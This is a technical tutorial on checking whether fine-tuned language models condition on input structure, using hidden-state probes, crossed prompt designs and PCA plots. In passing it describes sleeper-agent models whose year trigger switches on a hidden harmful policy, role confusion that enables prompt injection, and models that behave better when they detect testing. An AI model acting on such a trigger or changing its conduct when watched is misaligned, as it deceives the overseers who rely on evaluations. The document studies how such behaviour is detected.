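# Testing whether a fine-tuned language model conditions on input structure by analysing its hidden states

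## What it means for a fine-tuned model to condition on input structure

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The examples often contain structural cues as well as content, such as a tag that names a record's source, a marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, or a phrase that occurs in only some inputs. Researchers want to know whether the model learned to behave differently depending on these cues. In a common test, they extract the model's internal activations for a set of inputs containing the cues, project them onto a plane and look for clusters.

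In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on short "definitions" that each linked a made-up alias to a famous person, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the "reliable" tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other tag contradicted them. Neither string meant anything beforehand, so any systematic difference in how the model treated them had to come from the fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the model further on new definitions, it learned slightly more from those with the reliable tag.

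Suppose someone feeds this model a few hundred new definitions, half with each tag, and plots its activations. Two clean clusters appear, one per tag. The plot alone does not show that the model has learned to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The same clusters might appear in the model before any fine-tuning, simply because the tags are different strings. They might also appear in a fine-tuned model whose outputs hardly depend on the tags.

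### Hidden states and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds two things to every token's vector: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms the vector in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the update for layer ℓ. With normalisation left out, it amounts to

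h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn[h(ℓ−1)]

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP[h′(ℓ)]

The hidden state is the vector h that the model computes for one token at one layer. Its length is fixed for each model. In the two models that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines, it is 2,048 numbers for Qwen and 2,816 for Gemma. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 of these vectors, so any plot shows only a selection. Many researchers use the last token of the prompt because the model uses that token's final-layer hidden state to predict the next token.

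Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that define what each layer does. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to selected weight matrices. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied LoRA only to the query and key matrices, which set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Even an update that narrow can alter the hidden states at every later layer. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and they call it their base model. In this usage, "base model" means the model just before the fine-tuning under test, whatever training came earlier.

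### Structural variables and proxies

The structural variable is the feature of the input's form that is being tested. Often it is a role marker. Chat models receive a conversation as one text, in which special tokens open and close each turn and label it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. Delimiters separate parts of a turn, for instance by wrapping a task description in one pair of markup tags and the material to be processed in another. The Pythia experiment used metadata tags, which label a record's source. Order can also matter. In the same experiment, the effect disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. The variable can also be a trigger phrase, which switches a behaviour on. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models that behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follow a hidden, harmful policy when it gives 2024.

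A model can fit its training data without relying on the structural variable if some other feature, called a proxy, varies along with it. Wang and colleagues trained models to obey the system turn and treat the user turn as data. When they swapped the contents of the two turns, the outputs stayed largely the same, because the models had been following certain types of task regardless of role. Adding swapped examples to the training set helped, but the researchers then found another proxy, closeness to the beginning of the text. In one test the fine-tuned model ignored the user's planted instruction every time, but its success rate fell below 50% when a few harmless sentences came before the system's key instruction. Clusters labelled "system" and "user" in such a model's hidden states could just as well reflect position in the text.

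### Conditioning, and the part that is learned

Conditioning is a change in the model's output distribution when the structural variable changes and the content stays the same. Write c for a piece of content, s₀ and s₁ for two values of the structural variable, and p(y | c, s) for the probability that model M gives to output y. The amount of conditioning is then

C(M) = E over c of D[ p(y | c, s₀) ‖ p(y | c, s₁) ]

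where E is an average over a set of contents and D is a divergence, a number that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they part. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so a study has to fix the order or pick a symmetric measure.

This definition has a precedent in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024). They define a "separation score" as the expected divergence between a model's outputs when the same string is in the instruction slot and when it is in the data slot. A model that made no distinction between the two slots would score zero. ("Separation" here describes outputs, whereas for hidden states it means how distinct two groups of vectors are.) Because summing over every possible output is infeasible, they estimate the score by checking replies for telltale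 words. For example, they insert a request for the name of a group of crows into a text whose sentiment the model should classify. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has carried out the request instead of treating it as part of the text to classify.

Learned conditioning is the part that the base model did not already show:

L = C(fine-tuned model) − C(base model)

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The base model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 under one tag and 0.5 under the other, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.5. The KL divergence C rises from about 0.02 to 0.37 nats, so learned conditioning L is about 0.35 nats. L can be negative, since fine-tuning may make a model less sensitive to the tag. It can also be zero when the model's behaviour has reversed. For example, if the probability of "yes" under the first tag falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and stays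 at 0.5 under the other, C is the same before and after training. L should therefore be reported with the underlying probabilities.

By this standard, the published Pythia result is not yet evidence of conditioning. The test questions had no tags, and the tag affected how much a later round of training left in the weights. One could measure conditioning by giving the fine-tuned model the same alias and name under each tag and comparing what it writes next.

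### Encoded, changed, used

Someone who concludes from a cluster plot that a model "learned to condition on the tags" is making three claims. The first is that the hidden states *encode* the structure, meaning they carry enough information to recover which tag the input had. The second is that fine-tuning *changed* how they carry it, for example by moving the groups further apart or making the distinction appear at an earlier layer. The third is that the model *uses* the information to choose its output. A model has to encode the tags to use them, because its output comes from the hidden states, but it can encode them without using them. It may also use them exactly as its base model did, with nothing changed by fine-tuning.

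A model can encode which tag it was given with little or no training on the tags. When the tag opens the prompt, the hidden state at the tag is the same whatever definition follows, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A plot of a few hundred such states would therefore show two points, one per tag. A model that had never been trained on the tags would also separate them perfectly.

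At later positions, the hidden state also reflects the content, but the tag still affects it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states in a standard transformer language model. They treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a form of smoothness which implies that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights make an attention head copy the differing token into the last position. Randomly drawn weights therefore give different states with probability one, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. The result also holds at random initialisation,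 before the model has learned anything.

They also looked for counterexamples in six trained models, counting two states as identical if the distance between them was below one millionth. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. An exception arises when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input to the first layer. A researcher would create this exception in the base model by adding two new tag tokens to the vocabulary and giving both the same starting vector.

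Different states need not form clusters, though. Clusters appear only if the tag shifts the states in a similar direction across many contents, and by enough to stand out against the variation between contents. The theorem guarantees neither condition. It does make it nearly certain, before any experiment, that the tag is encoded, so that is a poor hypothesis to test.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to output distributions. Under the same mild conditions, the output distributions for two different system prompts have a divergence strictly above zero. So C(base model) is almost never exactly zero, for any pair of tags. A study can still measure how large the conditioning is and how much of it the base model lacked.

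A change in hidden states is not enough to show that fine-tuning changed how a model responds to input structure, because any weight update changes hidden states somewhere. For example, *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) took 21 last-layer states of 4,096 numbers each, from seven prompts in three versions of a model, and a simple classifier identified the version with 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that the versions differ, but it doesn't show whether they respond differently to any feature of the input.

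*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) provides a cleaner case. Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on six datasets in succession, each about different people under random aliases. Classifiers trained on the hidden states could tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, including aliases absent from the classifiers' own training data. On a model without the fine-tuning, they scored 50%, the level of chance. The whole gain came from fine-tuning, because a random alias contains no information about its stage. A tag, by contrast, is present in the input, so a classifier may well score near 100% even on the base model. Accuracy then has no room to rise, and detecting a change in the encoding requires another measure. The experiments also show that a plot can hide a difference that classifiers detect, since the two-dimensional projections overlapped substantially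 where the classifiers did well.

Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A classifier trained on the states will still find that information. For example, the theorem implies that the fine-tuned role models' hidden states almost surely differ when the role markers do, yet swapping the contents of the turns hardly affected their output.

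### The tools and where they come from

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as the tag, from frozen hidden states. Dimensionality reduction compresses vectors of thousands of numbers into two or three coordinates for plotting. A behavioural test compares the model's outputs on inputs that differ only in the structural variable. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run to test how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a common choice of vector, the difference between the mean hidden states of two conditions. Probes and projections give evidence about whether the hidden states encode the variable and, when run on both the base and fine-tuned models, whether fine-tuning changed that encoding. Showing that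 the model uses the variable requires behavioural tests, and showing that the output depends on those particular hidden states also requires interventions such as patching or steering.

Researchers were studying projections of hidden states before the transformer existed. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Probing was popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Two newer projection methods, t-SNE from 2008 and UMAP from 2018, mainly try to keep neighbouring points together, and have joined PCA as standard ways to plot a network's layers.

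All three methods are in current use. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) applies them to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using the same problems in several languages. The states cluster by language in the layers near the input and output and mix in the layers between, so whether clusters appear depends on the layer chosen. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserts a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and plots the final token's states. These states largely overlap just before a certain layer and form ten distinct groups at that layer. *Gaze Heads* (2026) studies a model that describes comic strips and finds that the states for six prompts, each asking about a different panel, form clusters in the middle layers, the same range identified in its steering experiments.

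Security researchers probe for roles because an attack can succeed when a model treats an attacker's text in a web page or email as an instruction from its user. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* trains its role probes on web documents whose text stays the same while the role marker around it changes, to keep the probes from detecting a document's topic instead of its role.

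## Choosing prompts that separate structure from content

Suppose a researcher tests the tagged Pythia model on new definitions and gives each definition only one tag. If the definitions with one tag are mostly about scientists and those with the other are mostly about athletes, two clusters may appear because of the topics rather than the tags. Collecting more definitions of the same two kinds would not help, so the researcher has to choose prompts in which tag and content vary independently.

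### Crossed prompts

In a set of crossed prompts, every content appears with every value of the structural variable. For 200 definitions and two tags, that makes 400 prompts, in pairs that differ only in the tag. To see the benefit, write the hidden state at a chosen position, such as the last token, as a sum:

h(c, s) = m + a(c) + b(s) + e(c, s)

Here m is the overall mean, a(c) is the average shift for content c, and b(s) is the average shift for tag s. The remainder e(c, s) is specific to the combination and averages to zero over the contents. In a crossed set, both groups contain the same contents, so the a terms cancel and the difference between the group means is exactly b(s₁) − b(s₀). In an uncrossed set, the difference also includes the average of a over the contents with tag s₁, minus its average over the contents with tag s₀. Crossing removes this extra term at any sample size,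 while assigning contents to tags at random only makes it small in a large sample.

Crossing also provides the pairs needed to compute a difference vector, h(c, s₁) − h(c, s₀), for each content, which an uncrossed set lacks. If these vectors point in similar directions, the tag has a consistent effect across contents.

The contents should be new to the model. If the researcher reused training definitions that had all carried the "reliable" tag, every prompt in one group would be a text from the training data, and every prompt in the other would be an altered version. The groups could then separate because the model had memorised one set of texts.

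### Length, wording and layout

The two tags should take up the same number of tokens. Two six-character strings can split into different numbers of tokens, which would put every later token at a different position under each tag. A probe could then distinguish the inputs by position instead of by the tag's identity. Researchers can prevent this by counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer and choosing tags with equal counts.

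When the two sets of prompts cannot share their text, the researcher has to match lengths across different prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared benchmark questions (median length 248 characters) with ordinary chat requests (median 113). Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat requests from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts in each set. This largely rules out length as an explanation, but the two sets still differ in source, vocabulary and layout.

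In multiple-choice prompts, the position of an answer can correlate with the label. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses 400 items, each labelled as text from testing or from deployment (ordinary use). In each class, half the items list "Testing" as option A and half as option B, so a probe that detects only the answer letter cannot predict the class.

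A literal tag has a fixed form, so only the text around it can vary. Other structural variables, such as whether a prompt announces a test, can take many forms, and a study that uses only one phrasing may measure the effect of that phrasing more than the effect of the announcement. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this problem in ten open models. Noël wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, all with the same task text. Each of the 36 pairings gave a direction, the difference between the mean hidden states under its two phrasings.

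Directions from the same pairing, computed on separate halves of the task items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between directions from different pairings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More items would hardly have changed this, since the direction from a single item already had a similarity of 0.9925 with its pairing's full direction. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the phrasing. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models takes about nine pairings, on the favourable assumption that the models differ as much as published scores imply.

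The performance of deception probes similarly depends on the instructions in the system prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, datasets, layers and token selections. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training dataset.

A test set should therefore contain several wordings, with some held out from the probe's training. If the probe still works on the held-out wordings, the separation does not depend on one phrase. Held-out layouts can similarly check whether it depends on position or punctuation. For example, in a test for roles, putting harmless text before the system turn would separate the role from closeness to the beginning of the prompt, the proxy that Wang and colleagues found.

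### Dummy tags and splits by content

Crossing leaves one other explanation for a difference in hidden states, which is that the tag strings themselves differ. A dummy tag that never occurred in training helps measure this effect. It should have the same number of tokens as the trained tags and appear in the same place in the prompt. For the Pythia model, it would be another random six-character string.

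With two dummy tags, the researcher can run each piece of content under all four tags and compare how well the trained pair and the dummy pair separate. If the dummies separate just as well, the difference between strings is enough to explain the clusters. Several dummy pairs are better than one, because some pairs of strings differ more than others. Comparing a trained tag with a dummy is less informative, because the trained tag appeared many times in training and the dummy never did, and that difference alone could separate them.

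A probe also needs separate prompts for training and testing. Splitting a crossed set randomly by row would put many contents in both the training set and the test set, which can make the test score too low or too high. If each content occurs once with each tag, a probe that memorises a content under the first tag will give the wrong answer when that content appears in the test set under the second. If each combination of content and tag occurs in several layouts, the test set will contain near copies of training rows with the same label, and memorising raises the score. Assigning each content entirely to the training set or the test set prevents both errors.

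Noël grouped repeated texts in this way when scoring a classifier based on word counts, and the score fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.993. But only 5 of those 400 prompts were repeats, whereas in a crossed set every piece of content repeats.

### When every class has its own source

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens when prompts don't cross structure with content. The study tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, represents three types of reasoning differently. It used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the hypothesis that best explains some observations. All 750 problems went into the same template, but the benchmarks still differed in form. LogiQA problems have a passage and four options,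 ARC problems are science questions with four options, and αNLI problems have only two options.

The researchers extracted the state of the last input token at every layer and trained a linear probe to predict the reasoning type. The probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% in cross-validation at layer 32, where a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters. This rise would be expected under either explanation, because every prompt ended with the same words and the last token's state could differ between prompts only after attention had brought in information from earlier text.

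Sahoo and colleagues then looked for format confounds, which are differences in layout, length or source that vary with the label. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because each reasoning type came from its own benchmark. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe remained near-perfect, so the number of options could not fully explain its accuracy. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. That figure is hard to explain, because two options always meant αNLI, so such a classifier should get all of those problems right and half of the others, for about 67% overall.

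Their main test used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from its source, number of options and response length. They subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on the residual. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

The test could not have come out otherwise. Regression on a set of source indicators leaves residuals rᵢ that sum to zero within each source k:

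Σ rᵢ = 0, summed over all items i from source k

Since source and label coincide, the average residual is also zero within each reasoning type, so a linear probe cannot use the residuals to tell the types apart. At zero weights, the logistic regression gradient for class k is πₖ Σ rᵢ (over all items) minus Σ rᵢ (over the items in class k), where πₖ is the share of items in that class. Both sums are zero, and because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best fit. The probe therefore gives every item the same prediction, and its accuracy is one third. In practice, the accuracy is only close to one third, because ridge regression shrinks its estimates slightly and cross-validation adds noise.

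None of this depends on why the states differed. If Qwen3-14B had three separate reasoning mechanisms and ignored format, the residual accuracy would still have been about a third. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length, which would leave differences in vocabulary and topic. The experiment shows that, with one benchmark per reasoning type, nobody can tell from these states whether the clusters reflect format or reasoning. This is a good reason to distrust the clusters, but it doesn't show that the separation is all format.

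They offer two further pieces of evidence. One compares the model's written reasoning with a description of each reasoning type, using the model's last-layer states to measure similarity. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. The rate is low but above chance if the comparison included all 750 answers, since random matching would then seldom exceed 37%.

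The other is a steering test. While the model retried problems it had got wrong, they added the difference between two class means to its states at layer 32. Accuracy on these problems rose to 40.0%, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of equal size. Five random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With only 20 random directions, p could fall below 0.05 only if the chosen direction beat all of them. The test used at most 15 problems, so the gap is little more than one problem, and the result is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one.

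Fine-tuning data often confound structure with content. If one tag always marks encyclopedia articles and another always marks forum posts, no regression on hidden states from these data can separate the effect of the tag from that of the source. Adding prompts with the tags swapped, so that forum posts carry the encyclopedia tag and encyclopedia articles carry the forum tag, makes it possible to separate the two effects.

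### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Researchers have argued over a similar confound in probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when tested would make safety evaluations misleading. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The best probe from each of six training sets had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt (0.5 is chance).

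They compared one of these probes, which scored 0.816, with three controls: a random direction (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the probe had picked up evaluation awareness rather than a spurious correlation.

These controls don't rule out other cues. Most of the test prompts in the scoring set are multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. On the same 400 prompts, Noël found that a classifier based only on word counts scored 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, and "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Length alone scored 0.595, close to Nguyen and colleagues' figure, so their length control was accurate but didn't account for vocabulary. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects anything more abstract. As Noël points out, the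 result doesn't show that the probe relied on vocabulary, because the word-count classifier was trained on this set's labels and the probe was not.

The random-direction control was also too easy to beat. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for each real probe, using the same 400 prompts, but scored the random direction at one fixed layer. Noël reanalysed a different study, of four Qwen2.5 models, and also chose the best layer for directions built from shuffled labels. The scores for these directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores.

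Structure and content need to be crossed in both the training prompts and the scoring prompts. The probe that scored 0.816 was trained on well-matched pairs of prompts, with the same question and different answers, but the scoring set introduced a confound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has a similar imbalance. Its probe comes from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, but the prompts that test it come from separate datasets, including chat requests and school mathematics problems.

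Devbunova tried to break the link between format and context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by using four kinds of prompt. The first two, benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, are the usual contrast. The third kind was chat requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The fourth was opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which served as evaluation prompts in a casual format. Devbunova trained one probe on only the first two kinds and another on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

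| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe clearly followed layout. When the rewriting model made the requests formal in tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. The rewriting model also added filled-in answers to some prompts. Until Devbunova removed them, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

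It is less clear whether the 94.5% are errors. A request rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and it counts as a deployment prompt only because of its origin. Conversely, the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model.

Devbunova crossed format with context, but a prompt's source still predicted its label, the same problem that undermined the reasoning study. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The second probe may have learned an abstract idea of evaluation, or to recognise what ShareGPT users ask about. A random split would also have let a request and its rewrite, which have the same label, be divided between the training and test sets.

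Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four-part dataset to test whether prompts can still be classified when their format no longer reveals the answer. They first asked models to classify the prompts. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, and the best of 32 model runs reached only 0.622. Probes on ten Gemma models did somewhat better, with AUROCs from 0.631 to 0.752 at the best layer and from 0.459 to 0.601 when averaged over all layers. Selecting the best layer inflates the higher scores, so the evidence for a remaining signal is moderate at most.

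Nayan and colleagues also report a much stronger result from a logistic-regression probe, which they trained on the original versions of the 400 testing and deployment prompts and applied to altered versions of held-out prompts. The alterations reduced Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe stayed at 0.98 or above. They infer that the internal signal does not depend on format.

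But the alterations in this experiment only added text. One appended an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, and the others began with a statement that the assistant was undergoing testing. The original prompt kept all the words that separate the two classes, so a probe that relied on vocabulary would also have continued to work. A probe based on the difference between class means stayed near chance on the same prompts, so the finding also depends on the type of probe. These studies leave open whether the models represent evaluation as such, because the highest scores come from prompts whose source reveals the label, and better-controlled prompts give lower scores.

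### The same confound in fine-tuned models

None of these researchers fine-tuned their models to distinguish tests from deployment before probing them. The confound also affects fine-tuned models, because it lies in the prompts. A fine-tuned model still encodes layout and vocabulary, so uncrossed prompts will produce clusters in it too. If its training data contains the same correlation, the model can also learn the proxy. Fine-tuning might then increase the separation between two groups of prompts without teaching the model anything about the intended distinction.

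To study this distinction, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it on edited answers, which contained the sign if the prompt came from a benchmark and omitted it if the prompt was an ordinary chat request. In this second stage, the prompt's format was therefore correlated with the presence of the sign.

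When the system prompt identified the model as a member of the family but did not mention testing, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Both are evaluations, so the model was responding to whether the question looked like a test. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. When it stated the opposite, the MMLU rate fell to 0.1%. Only the framing changed in these comparisons, so they show that the model also responds to an explicit statement about whether it is being evaluated. Comparing one benchmark with another could not have shown this.

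Even a single word can be a confound. In BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, every prompt in the study began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. One of the interpretability methods Donnelly and colleagues tested separated the BBH prompts almost perfectly at the start of the user's turn, before the model had processed the task. Plotting the states from that position would show two clusters that matched the model's later behaviour but reflected only the opening word. Giving every task both openings would remove this confound.

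## Extracting hidden states and projecting them to two dimensions

The researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves some of the hidden states. For the tagged Pythia model, each of the 400 runs produces a vector of 2,560 numbers for every token at each of 32 layers. A typical plot shows one vector per prompt, and the possible meaning of its clusters depends on which token and layer that vector comes from.

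### Which token to read

The hidden state at the tag is the least informative choice, because even a model never trained on the tags separates them there. Their embeddings already differ before the first layer, and that difference stays in the hidden state unless a later layer cancels it.

A word in the definition has the same embedding under both tags. If it also has the same position, its hidden state is identical in the two runs until an attention module brings in information from the tag. A difference at such a token therefore shows that the model has moved information about the tag to it. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues makes some difference almost certain, so the size and consistency of the difference matter more than whether there is one.

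Chat prompts usually end with a few template tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the instruction ends before the prompt does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the hidden states from the last token of the instruction to the last token of the prompt. The states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, rather than by whether the model refuses it, only at the last token of the instruction. In the tag test, states at the last prompt token may similarly separate because the model is about to begin a different answer for each kind of prompt. That would be relevant to whether the model uses the tag, but it would not by itself show that the model represents the tag.

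Averaging over several tokens makes the result less dependent on any one word. The average should cover only content tokens, since including the tag would bring back the trivial difference. It should also leave out the first token of the prompt. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that almost every token in LLaMa-7B's vocabulary has a state with a very large norm (vector length) in the middle layers when it is the first token of an input.

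*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a state of this kind keeps nearly the same norm and direction across inputs. Averaging over T tokens divides this vector by T, so its contribution depends on prompt length. If its norm is 3,000, it contributes 150 to a 20-token average and 120 to a 25-token average. Two tags with different token counts could then form separate clusters because of prompt length alone.

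### Which layer, and where in the layer

Ning and colleagues recorded six vectors in each layer: the outputs of its two normalisation steps, its attention module and its MLP, and the running sum after each of the two additions. The hidden state, as defined earlier, is the running sum after the MLP. Many models normalise this sum again after the last layer, and common software often returns the last hidden state already normalised.

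In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 64% of the variance among Pythia-160M's states just before the final normalisation and 6% after it.

No single layer suits every model. In the experiment that inserted a concept at one of ten positions, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* finds that the groups jump from overlapping to distinct at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. A researcher who read only the middle layer would have missed the jump in Qwen and Gemma and come within a layer of it in LLaMA. It's safer to extract every layer and show layers at regular intervals than to show only the one with the cleanest clusters.

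### Centring and scaling

Most researchers subtract the mean state before projecting. They should subtract one mean, computed over all the prompts, because subtracting a separate mean for each tag would remove the difference between tags that they are looking for. Without centring, the first axis of a PCA plot may mostly point from the origin towards the mean state, which leaves only one axis for the variation between prompts. Ning and colleagues did not centre, so as to keep the position of the origin.

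Dividing each vector by its norm keeps only its direction. This prevents a few long vectors from dominating the plot, but it also removes any effect the tag has on the norm.

With crossed prompts, the researcher can also take each definition's two states, one under each tag, and subtract their mean from each. This removes the average effect of the content, a(c) in the earlier notation, so the plot shows how the tag changes each definition's state. The separation will look larger than it is in the original states, so the researcher should also show the unadjusted plot.

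### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the n saved states hᵢ, whose mean is h̄:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

S vₖ = λₖ vₖ

The eigenvector v₁, with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, is the direction in which the states vary most. The second eigenvector, v₂, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v₁. Each prompt's coordinates in the plot are v₁ · (hᵢ − h̄) and v₂ · (hᵢ − h̄). Component k accounts for a share λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports how many components it takes for these shares to total 95%, which indicates how much a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

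PCA is an orthogonal projection, so two points are never further apart in the plot than in the full space. If a line separates two groups in the plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space. The size of a cluster shows how much its states vary in the two plotted directions, but not in the others.

Overlap in a PCA plot is much weaker evidence. Suppose the content makes the states vary in two directions, with standard deviations of 5 and 3. The tag shifts them by 1 in a third direction, where the standard deviation within each group is only 0.1. The gap is ten times that standard deviation, so the groups are almost perfectly distinct. But the variances in the three directions are 25, 9 and 0.26, and the plot shows only the first two directions, so it would look like a single cloud with the tags mixed together.

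Ning and colleagues reduced some of their data to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, token position produced a clear pattern in every pair, while in LLaMa the pattern appeared only in the earlier components. A tag could equally well appear only in the later ones.

### When a few coordinates dominate

The first components may also reflect a handful of extreme values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives a common definition of "massive activations": the largest value in the hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Such values occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, often including the first.

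Delisle and Tan found that a single component accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They then left out the first token of each text and ran PCA again on several of the models. The table gives the first component's percentage of the variance in each case.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
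| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but not in the other two models. The Llama result depends on the start token that the tokenizer normally adds. When Delisle and Tan turned it off, the first component's share was 91.3% even without the first token. Filtering by norm can work better. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of states with the largest norms reduced the first component's share at one layer from 99.7% to 2.9%.

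A plot of one late token per prompt contains no first-token states, so it avoids part of this problem. But other tokens can have extreme values too, so the problem seen in the Pythia figures could still affect the tag experiment. When Delisle and Tan fixed the dominant component at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss per predicted token rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, so the component isn't just noise. Researchers can leave it out of a plot to see the rest of the variation, but that doesn't show that the model can do without it.

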